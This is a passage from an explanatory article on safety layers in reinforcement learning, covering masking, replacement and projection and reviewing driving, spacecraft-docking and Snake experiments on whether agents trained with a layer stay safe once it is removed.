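# Training reinforcement-learning agents with and without a safety layer: what transfers and what constraints cost

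## Reinforcement learning, safety layers and the four ways to combine training and deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. It has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, and engineers apply the same methods to cars, robots, drones and spacecraft. An error in a game does little harm, but some errors on a road or a factory floor break equipment or injure people, and an agent that learns by trial and error will make such errors.

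A safety layer is a component that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or changes the action if it is unsafe. Researchers also call it a shield, a safety filter or run time assurance. Engineers can have the layer active during training, during deployment (when the trained agent does its job), during both or during neither. The choice affects what the agent learns and may affect how well it does its task.

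### The basic terms

For example, an agent might control a cart on a straight track that has to park close to a wall. Once a second, the agent receives the *state*, here the cart's distance to the wall and its speed. It then picks an *action*: brake, coast or accelerate. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually gives each action a probability, such as 20% for braking, 30% for coasting and 50% for accelerating. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that the designer sets in advance. In this example, the reward might be −1 for every second that passes, +20 for standing still within half a metre of the wall and −100 for hitting it. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*.

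The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward of an episode, in which later rewards often count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the 20 points for parking are worth 20 × 0.9³ = 14.58 if they are three steps away. The *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy, and the Q-function gives the expected return of taking a particular action in that state. At the start of training the agent has no useful estimate of either, so it must try actions whose results it cannot predict. This *exploration* is why an untrained agent hits the wall.

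Many algorithms give the agent two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a running estimate of the value function. The algorithm compares outcomes with the critic's estimate. If the cart brakes and the outcome is better than the estimate, the algorithm makes braking more likely in that state, and if the outcome is worse, it makes braking less likely.

Algorithms also differ in which policy's experience they can learn from. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns from actions its current policy has just chosen. PPO runs the policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and makes several passes over this batch of data to improve the policy before collecting a new batch. A clipping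 rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, for example 20%, in one round.

*Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that an older policy, a random explorer or some other controller chose. Q-learning is the classic case. After each step from state s to state s′ it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Nothing in this rule depends on who chose the action a. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, is an off-policy method with an actor that maximises reward and its own randomness together, which keeps it exploring. PPO and SAC recur throughout the research on safety layers; Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*,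 for instance, picked them to represent the two families.

### Why a safe action requires looking ahead

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish the states that satisfy the safety rule now from the *safe set*, the states from which some sequence of actions can still avoid failure. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid hitting it. A safety layer that checked only for damage would let the car reach that state.

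For the parking cart the safe set has a simple formula. Suppose the brakes can take off at most 1 metre per second of speed each second. A cart with speed v then needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a cart that approaches the wall from distance d is in the safe set as long as

2d − v² ≥ 0, or v ≤ √(2d).

The highest safe speed is 2 metres per second at 2 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second at 8 metres, so quadrupling the distance only doubles the safe speed. The layer checks an action by predicting the state that would follow and testing whether that state is in the safe set.

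Few real machines allow such a simple formula. Engineers can try to compute a safe set in advance, but for complicated systems the calculation becomes intractable or yields a set much smaller than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, from the predicted state and check whether it ends somewhere safe. This needs computing power while the machine runs, and errors in the model grow with the length of the simulation.

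The safety layer will tend to reject some safe actions. A *permissive* layer intervenes only when safety requires it, while an over-cautious one intervenes earlier or more often. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) quantifies permissiveness using a filter that samples many possible futures. If the filter intervenes, the chance of drawing a safe future after the proposed action was at most ε. At ε = 0, the filter overrides the agent only when no safe future remains.

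### Masking, replacement and projection

An *intervention* is one occasion on which the layer blocks or changes an action, either by making the *executed action* differ from the *proposed action* or by removing options before the agent can propose them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into three kinds, which can be compared using a single state of the cart. The cart is 3.75 metres from the wall and moves at 1.5 metres per second. If it accelerates by 1 metre per second over the next second, it will be 1.75 metres from the wall at a speed of 2.5 metres per second. Accelerating is therefore unsafe, because the cart will need 3.125 metres to stop.

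*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The layer tests all three actions, and only braking and coasting lead to states in the safe set. It removes acceleration and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 100%, so braking goes from 20% to 40% and coasting from 30% to 60%. In Q-learning, the mask also applies to the "best next action" in the update, so that the value estimate is not based on an action the layer would block. Masking suits short lists of actions. With a continuous range of steering angles or motor forces, the layer has to describe the whole range of safe actions at once, and if it can verify only one or two, the agent has too little left to explore.

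In *replacement*, the agent chooses an action first, and the layer tests only that action. If the agent proposes accelerating and the action fails the test, a backup controller brakes fully. Some designs draw a random safe action instead. The layer needs only one tested fallback, so replacement is practical where checking every option would take too long.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot in an F-16 who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before its automatic collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system works without a model of how the pilot chooses commands, and the same principle lets engineers put a safety layer around a neural network they cannot verify. The collision avoidance system also had to avoid intervening unnecessarily,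 so its designers measured when pilots themselves would pull up and settled on a margin of 1.5 seconds. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off.

*Projection* changes the proposal as little as it can:

executed action = the safe action a with the smallest ‖a − a_proposed‖²

The double bars stand for distance. Suppose the cart can now choose any acceleration a between −1 and +1. After one second its distance will be 2.25 − a/2 and its speed 1.5 + a, so the condition for safety becomes 2(2.25 − a/2) ≥ (1.5 + a)². Within the cart's range, this holds for every a up to 0.5. The agent proposed +1, and the nearest safe action is +0.5, which brings the cart to 2 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, the highest safe speed at that distance. Under replacement, the cart would have braked at −1. A working system would keep a margin for error, since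 this cart must now brake fully at once to avoid hitting the wall.

With several controls the calculation stays short if the safety rule is linear. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, who use the term "safety layer" for this kind of projection, train a network to predict how each control will change a quantity that must stay below a limit C. If the quantity now stands at c and the vector g holds the predicted effect of each control, then

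executed action = a_proposed − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·a_proposed + c − C) / (g·g)).

Suppose a machine has two motors and a temperature limit of 1.0. The temperature is 0.9, and full power adds 0.3 from the first motor and 0.1 from the second. The agent proposes full power on both, which would bring the temperature to 1.3. Then λ = (1.3 − 1.0)/(0.3² + 0.1²) = 3, and the layer runs the motors at 0.1 and 0.7, which brings the temperature to exactly 1.0. The motor that heats more takes the larger cut. The formula assumes that at most one limit binds at a time. Dalal and colleagues learn g from episodes of random actions, so the protection depends on how accurate that learned prediction is.

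Projection often relies on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Under the rule described in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), h may fall, but the maximum rate allowed shrinks as h nears zero, and at zero h may not fall at all. For the approaching cart, h = 2d − v² works, and at h = 0 the rule allows only full braking.

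### The original shielding proposal

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the shield from software verification research to reinforcement learning. Their method requires a coarse model of what the environment might do and a set of safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". An algorithm combines the model and the rules into a game in which the environment makes any move the model permits, the system answers with an action, and the system loses if it ever breaks a rule. Solving the game gives the states from which the system can always win, which form a safe set for the model. The shield then permits exactly those actions that lead to a winning state whatever the environment does next.

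Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank to show how a shield plans ahead. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow can add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible given its model. With a coarser model, the shield also has to guard against events that the model includes but that cannot really happen.

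A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (masking). A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and overrides it if it is unsafe (replacement). The agent may also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank, agents with a shield did at least as well as agents without one and often learned faster.

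When a post-posed shield replaces the agent's proposed action with another, the learning algorithm needs a rule for crediting the result. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the executed action earned. With the second rule, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, since the shield will always correct them. The researchers conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, because even punishment cannot guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

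Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues link the choice of which action to record to the learning algorithm. Recording the proposed action suits on-policy methods such as PPO, which train on data from their own policy. Off-policy methods such as SAC can just as well learn from the executed action, which produced the next state. Both options allow an *intervention penalty*, a negative reward whenever the safety layer intervenes. Masking over a list of actions removes the need to choose, because the agent's action is always the one executed.

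### Penalties for failure and limits on expected cost

The −100-point penalty for hitting the wall is also a kind of safety measure, and a much simpler one, but it does nothing to prevent the first crash. As Dalal and colleagues point out, an agent has to violate a constraint often enough for the bad result to spread through its estimates before it learns to avoid the violation. An intervention penalty can be applied without a crash, but only if a working safety layer triggers it.

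A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps safety apart from reward. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards behind the cart example.) Each step now has a cost as well as a reward, and in the usual version the agent must

maximise the expected return, subject to: expected cost ≤ limit.

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per episode. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies this constraint. Such a limit is reasonable for gearbox wear but much less suitable for collisions with pedestrians. Krasowski (2024), in a dissertation on motion planning for autonomous vehicles, objects that reward functions and constrained optimisation both achieve safety only in expectation. A safety layer instead checks every action, from the first step of training.

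That test can still be wrong. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for layers with a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances and measurement error, and they consider the approach inapplicable without one. Even then, the guarantee may be limited. In driving, it often means only that the agent's car does not cause a collision, and another driver can still hit it.

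### The four combinations

Because the safety layer does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, engineers can decide separately whether to use it in training and in deployment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, a study of motorway driving by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, calls training with the layer *safe mode* and training without it *non-safe mode*. In non-safe mode the agent can fail and see the result, so training usually takes place in a simulator.

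| Layer in training | Layer in deployment | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent learns from its own failures and then acts alone. | Do penalties and experience make it safe enough? |
| Yes | No | The agent trains under protection and then loses it. | Does its policy stay safe, or has it come to need the layer? |
| Yes | Yes | The agent works with the same layer throughout. | How much return do the layer's restrictions cost, and how often must it intervene? |
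| No | Yes | The agent trains freely and meets the layer only at the end. | Does the agent perform worse when a layer it has never met changes its actions? |

An agent shows *dependence* when it needs the layer to act safely or finish its task. Counting crashes while the layer is active cannot reveal this. If the cart proposes full acceleration at every step and the layer corrects it every time, no collisions occur, but the policy is still dangerous. To detect dependence, researchers have to count the layer's interventions or test the agent with the layer off, which is why Hamilton and colleagues evaluated their agents both with and without it.

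## The highway experiment that compared safe mode with non-safe mode

In an early experiment from 2020, Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to drive on a highway, some with a safety layer and some without, and then tested every agent both with and without the layer. The agents trained with the layer crashed often when tested without it. When tested with the layer, the agents trained without it did at least as well as those trained with it.

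### The driving task

The traffic came from highD, a dataset of vehicle paths recorded at six places on German highways with two or three lanes. Krasowski and colleagues used 5.1 hours of it, divided into scenes of about 12.5 seconds. They removed one car from each scene and put the agent in its place. The goal area was the space the removed car had occupied at the end of the scene. They trained the agent on a random 80% of the scenes and tested it on the other 20%.

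The agent receives 16 numbers, including its own speed, its distance to the goal, and the distances and relative speeds of up to six cars within 150 metres. It chooses whether to change to the left lane, change to the right lane or stay in its lane, and a conventional motion planner turns the choice into a path. In both modes the agent must finish any lane change it starts.

Reaching the goal earns 100 points and causing a collision costs 100. At each step the agent also earns 5 points for being in the goal's lane and one point for every metre it has moved closer to the goal. Another term punishes driving too close to another car:

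penalty = −10 · (d_safe/d − 1), if the gap d is smaller than d_safe

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2 · 11.5) + 0.32 · v_f

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, 11.5 metres per second squared is the hardest possible braking, and 0.32 seconds is the reaction time. When the following car is travelling at 35 metres per second and the leading car at 30, the safe distance is about 25 metres. At those speeds, the penalty for a gap of 10 metres is about 15 points per step, and the penalty for a gap under 2.3 metres is larger than the penalty for a crash. An agent in non-safe mode therefore receives large penalties before it hits anything. In safe mode the layer prevents such gaps, so the agent never receives this penalty.

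### How the layer selects safe manoeuvres

The safety layer first computes every place that each surrounding car could reach, given the physical limits of cars and traffic rules such as the ban on driving backward on a highway. For each manoeuvre available to the agent, it then generates possible paths up to 2.7 seconds long and adds full braking to the end of each. A path passes if the agent's car never overlaps a place another car could occupy at that moment and the path ends in the safe set. The layer adds the braking only for this check, and the agent's car never carries it out.

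The layer masks any manoeuvre that has no safe path, along with lane changes that would take the car off the road. If no manoeuvre remains, an adaptive cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance for as long as necessary. The safety guarantee depends on the assumed physical limits. If they are too wide, the predicted areas fill the road and leave the agent little space, and if they are too narrow, another car can move outside its predicted area.

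Krasowski and colleagues compared three learning algorithms without the safety layer and chose PPO, which reached the goal most often. They trained two types of neural network in both safe and non-safe mode, for a total of four agents. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) uses only the current state, while the long short-term memory network (LSTM) also keeps a memory of earlier states.

### Results with the layer on and off

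Agents needed one million training steps in safe mode and three million in non-safe mode. But a step took 5.46 seconds on average in safe mode, compared with 0.112 seconds in non-safe mode, mainly because the safety layer has to plan and check paths for every manoeuvre, not just the chosen one. Training in safe mode therefore took 16 times as long overall. During training, the non-safe agents caused collisions and broke the safe distance, while the safe agents never did either.

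| Agent | Goal reached, layer off | Collisions, layer off | Goal reached, layer on | Collisions, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-safe LSTM | 95.0% | 1.3% | 87% | 0% |
| Non-safe MLP | 97.1% | 0.8% | 87% | 0% |
| Safe LSTM | about 70% | about 23% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Safe MLP | about 36% | about 27% | 75.4% | 0% |

The approximate goal rates come from the researchers' report that the safe agents reached the goal 25% and 62% less often than the non-safe agents when both drove without the safety layer.

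Krasowski and colleagues think the safe agents crashed once the layer was off because they had never experienced dangerous situations, or the high penalties that come with them, and so could not deal with them. They conclude that the layer has to stay on in deployment. Their explanation accounts less well for another failure of the safe MLP agent, which neither crashed nor reached its goal in more than a third of the test scenes. This agent may have relied on the mask for more than avoiding collisions, for instance to rule out lane changes that led off the road.

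Adding the safety layer at deployment lowered the rate at which agents trained without it reached the goal by 8 and 10 percentage points. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that agents can train in non-safe mode and deploy in safe mode without losing performance, but this is true only in comparison with agents trained with the layer, which reached the goal in 87.5% and 75.4% of scenes. Training with the layer therefore did not reduce the drop in performance.

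The agent performs worse in safe mode partly because it is cautious. In dense traffic the predicted areas leave it little room, and Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that it drives more carefully there than people do. The human drivers in the recordings also broke the safe distance at times, so some goal areas may have been out of reach for any agent that had to keep that distance.

### Does masking leave the PPO gradient unchanged?

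The gradient is the direction in which a learning algorithm adjusts the network. In PPO, it depends on the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. Krasowski and colleagues argue that masking does not affect this ratio, because the agent only picks safe actions and the mask does not modify their probabilities. They conclude that masking leaves PPO's objective and gradient unchanged.

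But masking does change these probabilities, because the masked action's probability is redistributed among the safe actions. The sampling rule in the highway study has the same effect. It adds random noise to each safe action's score and picks the action with the highest result, which amounts to drawing from the rescaled probabilities. To see what happens to the ratio, suppose changing left is unsafe and one update shifts the policy as follows.

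| | Change left (masked) | Change right | Keep lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| New probability | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Ratio | – | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Old probability, rescaled | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| New probability, rescaled | 0% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Ratio, rescaled | – | 1.04 | 0.97 |

The ratio does not stay the same. If changing right turned out well and the clipping limit is 20%, PPO stops encouraging it at a ratio of 1.25 but continues at 1.04. For keeping the lane, even the direction differs: the unscaled ratio indicates that the agent now does this more often, when under the mask it does so less often. In general,

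rescaled ratio = unscaled ratio × (old total probability of safe actions / new total probability of safe actions).

In the example, the last factor is 0.5/0.6. The two ratios are equal only if the update does not change the total probability of the safe actions.

At the start of an update, the old and new policies are identical, so both ratios equal 1, but the gradients still differ. The network scores each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the agent moves to the right lane and this goes well, the gradient without a mask changes the scores for left, right and keeping the lane in the proportions −0.5, +0.8 and −0.3. With the mask, the proportions are 0, +0.6 and −0.6.

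Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, reach the same result for four equally likely actions. Masking one of the other actions reduces the gradient for the chosen action's logit from 0.75 to 0.67 and sets the gradient for the masked action's logit to zero. They also prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. Masking is therefore compatible with PPO, but only if the updates use the rescaled probabilities. This reason differs from the one in the highway study.

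Huang and Ontañón also tested agents in a simple strategy game that chose actions from the rescaled probabilities but were updated with the unscaled ones. The policy changed much more from one update to the next, and on the largest map the agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task instead of 18%. They still learned to play, and on the smallest map they collected more reward. If the highway program followed the published argument, the mistake could have made training in safe mode less stable, but it would not explain the crashes. In their later survey, Krasowski and colleagues define the masked policy with rescaled probabilities.

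The argument has a similar gap when it treats the value function as independent of the agent's actions. A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows from there, and a masked policy leads to different returns.

Because the masked gradient is zero for blocked actions, training does not directly lower the score for changing left in states where the layer blocks it. The agent can therefore keep a high probability of changing left in those states, which becomes visible only when the layer is off. Training without a mask has a different side effect. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when an agent learns to avoid invalid actions in the states it visits, the shared parts of the network can also suppress valid actions in states it has not visited.

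### Limits of the experiment

The experiment had only four agents, so differences in their results could be due to the training mode, the network, or the luck of a single training run. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that memory helped the safe LSTM agent, which reached the goal 12 percentage points more often than the safe MLP agent in the test. But the MLP agents had done slightly better on the training scenes. In a later survey, the group repeated each configuration with ten random seeds.

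The test set was also small. If the scenes did not overlap, 5.1 hours yield roughly 1,460 scenes, of which about 290 were used for testing. The difference between collision rates of 0.8% and 1.3% is then only about two crashes, which could be due to chance, but the jump from about 1% to 23% or more is far too large for that.

Most scenes were easy. The human drivers changed lanes in about one scene in ten, and the trained agents in about one in five, so staying in lane was often enough. Scenes also lasted only 12.5 seconds, which left little time for an early mistake to cause trouble later.

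The other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the agent did, so they did not brake when it cut in, as a real driver might. Krasowski and colleagues left collisions that the agent did not cause, such as another car hitting it from behind, out of the collision count. This makes the count fairer, but the experiment still does not show how traffic would have responded. The results also come from one task, one learning algorithm and one kind of intervention, masking.

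In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff later used 40-second scenes from the same recordings and a layer that projects continuous controls onto safe ones. Their safe agent again learned faster and caused no collisions in training. They did not test switching the layer on or off after training.

### The later study of urban driving

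*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extended the highway method to three intersections in the German city of Aachen. They compared training with and without a safety layer but tested each agent only in the mode it had trained in, so the study does not show whether safe behaviour transfers.

The agent could choose from 63 manoeuvres, each combining a lane choice, a direction at the intersection and an acceleration. The full safety layer checked the distances to other cars in the agent's lane and during lane changes, and it kept the agent out of the intersection whenever another car might enter its path. Two other agents each trained with only one of these checks. The baseline agent's mask removed only pointless manoeuvres, such as changing to a lane that does not exist. The table shows the share of test scenes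 in which each agent reached the goal, with its collision rate in brackets.

| Intersection | Baseline | Lane checks only | Intersection checks only | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9% (4.1%) | 75.8% (1.9%) | 43.3% (4.5%) | 29.9% (0.0%) |
| Frankenburg | 44.4% (7.2%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 25.3% (0.0%) |
| Heckstraße | 75.0% (1.4%) | 71.2% (2.4%) | 51.7% (2.4%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

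Only the full layer prevented all collisions, and it reduced performance far more than on the highway. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) attributes most of the loss to waiting. The layer does not account for right-of-way rules, so the car stands still until the intersection is certain to be free. The researchers had already excluded a fourth, more complex intersection because the agent mostly stopped there when the layer was on.

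The lane checks alone improved both goal-reaching and safety at two of the three intersections, but not at Heckstraße. The researchers conclude that an agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from. But the lane checks were also active during testing, so they may have improved the results without improving what the agent learned. Testing the same agent with the checks off, as in the highway experiment, would have distinguished between these explanations.

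## Whether agents trained with a safety layer stay safe without it

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and found that some of those trained with a safety layer did just as well without it, while others failed most of the time. The penalties used in training, the type of layer and chance all affected the result.

### How to test for dependence

Hamilton and colleagues test whether a trained agent depends on its safety layer by running it with and without the layer. They call the agent dependent if its return and success rate drop sharply without the layer.

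An agent can also fail without the layer because it never learned the task. Suppose cart A parks in 90 of 100 episodes with the layer on and 30 with it off, while cart B parks in 2 of 100 either way. Cart A has learned to park with the layer's help and depends on it. Cart B has not learned to park, so removing the layer can barely lower its success rate. Cart B may still hit the wall far more often without the layer, so researchers have to count crashes separately from successes.

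Even a large drop when the layer is removed does not prove that training with the layer caused the problem. An agent trained without the layer may also drive too fast, and would also do better with a layer to slow it down. The test therefore needs a comparison group trained under the same rewards but without the layer. In the highway experiment, the non-safe agents were this group.

Counting a safety layer's interventions avoids the crashes that can happen when an agent is tested without the layer, but the count is informative only if the layer is permissive. In a spacecraft task in the 880-agent study, one group of agents broke the speed limit about once per episode when flying without a safety layer. When the researchers switched on a projection layer for these agents, it still intervened 135 times per episode. A replacement layer intervened about once per episode for a similarly careful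 group.

### The design of the 880-agent study

The simplest of the three tasks is to balance a pendulum for 200 steps. The agent fails if the pendulum tips more than one radian (57 degrees) from upright. In the other two tasks, which differ only in having two or three dimensions, the agent docks a spacecraft. It starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. On the way it has to keep to a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

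speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 · distance

The speed limit is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. The safety layer enforces this limit and a cap of 10 metres per second in each direction. Breaking the speed limit does not end the episode, so an agent can exceed it for most of the flight and still dock.

Hamilton and colleagues compared five training configurations:

- no layer and no penalty
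- no layer, but a penalty for breaking the limits
- the layer without a penalty
- the layer with an intervention penalty
- the layer without a penalty, with the algorithm recording the executed action instead of the proposed one

The researchers built four safety layers for docking. Two use replacement, which they call "simplex", and two use projection, which they call an "active set-invariance filter". Each pair has an *explicit* layer, which has a formula for the safe set, and an *implicit* layer, which simulates a backup manoeuvre. The pendulum had only an implicit replacement layer.

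Using PPO and SAC as the learning algorithms brought the total to 88 combinations. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination, each with a different random seed (a number that determines the chance events in training). They ran every trained agent 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off.

### Results with the layer on and off

The pendulum agents almost never came to depend on the safety layer. PPO agents trained with the layer and no penalty earned about 988 of a possible 1,000 points whether the layer was then kept or removed. For the matching SAC agents, the published averages imply one failure in 1,000 episodes without the layer. By the end of training, these agents hardly ever triggered an intervention, so removing the layer made little difference.

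The exception was PPO trained with the executed actions recorded. With the layer on, these agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, but the layer intervened about 28 times per episode. Without it, they lasted 65 steps on average. Some of the recorded actions came from the backup controller rather than the agent's own policy, which does not suit an on-policy algorithm. In the docking tasks, PPO agents trained this way almost never docked, with or without the layer.

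Docking produced much more dependence. The table shows how often PPO agents docked successfully after training with each layer.

| Task and layer | No penalty, layer on | No penalty, layer off | Intervention penalty, layer on | Intervention penalty, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit replacement | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| 2D, implicit replacement | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| 2D, explicit projection | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
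| 2D, implicit projection | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |
| 3D, explicit replacement | 60% | 55% | 94% | 93% |
| 3D, implicit replacement | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |
| 3D, explicit projection | 68% | 54% | 89% | 89% |
| 3D, implicit projection | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In two dimensions, agents trained with the implicit replacement layer and no intervention penalty docked in 92% of episodes with the layer and 34% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the same kind of layer and an intervention penalty docked in 89% of episodes with it and 92% without it.

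The last row of the table reflects a fault in the layer rather than the agents' dependence on it. In three dimensions, the implicit projection layer intervened at almost every step, and almost no agent could dock with it on. Agents trained without the layer but penalized for breaking the limits docked in 80% of episodes with it off and 3% with it on.

Agents can also dock often while flying unsafely. In two dimensions, the success rate of agents trained with the explicit replacement layer and no penalty fell by only 2 percentage points without the layer, but they broke the limits 155 times per episode. Agents trained with projection and an intervention penalty still docked in nearly 80% of episodes without the layer, but they broke the limits more than 150 times per episode.

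### How much of the speeding comes from the missing penalty

This speeding may also come from training without a penalty for violations. In the comparison runs for the explicit replacement layer, PPO agents that trained with neither layer nor penalty broke the two-dimensional limits about 132 times per episode when flying alone, compared with 1.1 times for agents that trained with only the penalty. Without a penalty, speeding doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and it brings the reward for docking sooner.

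The drop in success has the same problem. One group of agents trained with neither a safety layer nor a penalty, so they could not have learned to rely on the layer. They docked in 73% of episodes with the implicit replacement layer on and in 27% with it off, a drop of 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the agents that trained with it.

Training with the layer did make the speeding worse, however. Without the layer, the agents that had trained with it flew shorter episodes, so a similar number of violations took up more of the flight. Dividing the average number of violations by the average episode length gives a rough share of steps in which an agent broke a limit:

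| Layer (2D docking, PPO, tested with the layer off) | Trained with neither layer nor penalty | Trained with the layer, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit replacement | 51% | 67% |
| Implicit replacement | 45% | 84% |
| Explicit projection | 44% | 92% |
| Implicit projection | 37% | 93% |

A cleaner comparison uses only agents trained with some kind of penalty. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained without a layer broke the limits about once per episode, and those trained with the explicit replacement layer broke them 1.2 times. Agents trained with the other layers broke them far more often: 148 times with implicit replacement, 153 with explicit projection and 156 with implicit projection. So with three of the four layers, an intervention penalty did not produce an agent that kept to the limits without the layer.

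Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the penalty was at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit but only 0.001 for each intervention. The agents trained with the implicit replacement layer and a penalty triggered about 108 interventions per episode in testing. They lost roughly 0.11 points for these, which is little compared with the one point they earned for docking. Speeding for 108 steps would have lost them at least 10.8 points. A larger intervention penalty might have prevented much of the dependence, but Hamilton and colleagues left that question to future work.

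Across the study, agents trained with a penalty for violations but no safety layer were consistently among the best when tested without the layer. If the training itself has to be safe, the researchers recommend using the layer with a penalty for its interventions.

### Why dependence varied

Hamilton and colleagues attribute the differences between safety layers to when they intervene. A replacement layer intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more and collects more varied data. Projection steers the agent away from the limit earlier, which restricts exploration and makes the data more repetitive. They found the explicit replacement layer best for training agents that do not need it later.

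The intervention penalty is also less informative with projection. In two-dimensional docking, projection layers intervened about 135 times per episode even for agents that hardly ever broke the limits on their own. An agent that flies carefully therefore receives nearly the same penalty as one that relies on the layer. With a replacement layer, a careful agent receives almost no penalty.

Neither explanation accounts for the implicit replacement layer, which agents trained with penalties came to depend on in two dimensions but not in three. The published returns may explain the difference. Agents trained with this layer and no penalty had an average return of 2.0 with the layer on in two dimensions, but −33.3 in three. Under the scoring rules, a return that low is possible only if the agents were speeding despite the layer. If the speeding penalty also applied during training, agents in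 the three-dimensional task would have been penalized whenever the layer failed to slow them down, and could have learned to slow down themselves. The explicit replacement layer, which also produced little dependence under penalties, has similarly low returns of −22.5 and −24.5.

Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that the random seed determines whether an agent becomes dependent on the safety layer, citing the large standard deviations in their results. This argument does not work for success rates, because a success rate of 34% always has a standard deviation of about 0.47, whether all ten agents dock in a third of their episodes or a few always dock and the rest never do.

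The comparison groups give better evidence of the role of chance. For each of the four layers, the researchers trained a new group of ten PPO agents with neither layer nor penalty. With the layer off, these groups should differ only by chance, but their success rates in two-dimensional docking ranged from 20% to 47%. The four groups trained with a penalty for violations ranged from 68% to 93%. A difference of 20 percentage points between two groups in this study may therefore be due to chance. The drop from 92% to 34% is much larger, and both figures come from the same ten agents.

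The researchers also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, but SAC agents hardly learned to dock at all. In two dimensions they succeeded in at most 6% of episodes with the layer on, so their success rate could not fall much without it. The researchers note that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind. SAC agents did become much less safe without the layer, and on this measure they were no less prone to dependence than PPO agents. In two dimensions, those trained with implicit replacement and an intervention penalty broke the limits 341 times per episode once the layer was removed, compared with 15 times for those trained without the layer and with a penalty for violations.

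### The two-player Snake experiment

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of the missing penalty by giving agents trained with a layer the same rewards for winning and losing as agents trained without one. Their agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake moves through a maze of corridors and collects apples of its own colour. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the opponent crash into its body. If the snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie.

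The agent chooses a corridor at each crossing. For each corridor, the safety layer uses a model of the opponent's habits to calculate the chance of a collision in the steps ahead, assuming the agent makes the safest choices from then on. It masks every corridor where this chance exceeds a threshold. If that would mask all of them, the layer leaves the safest one open.

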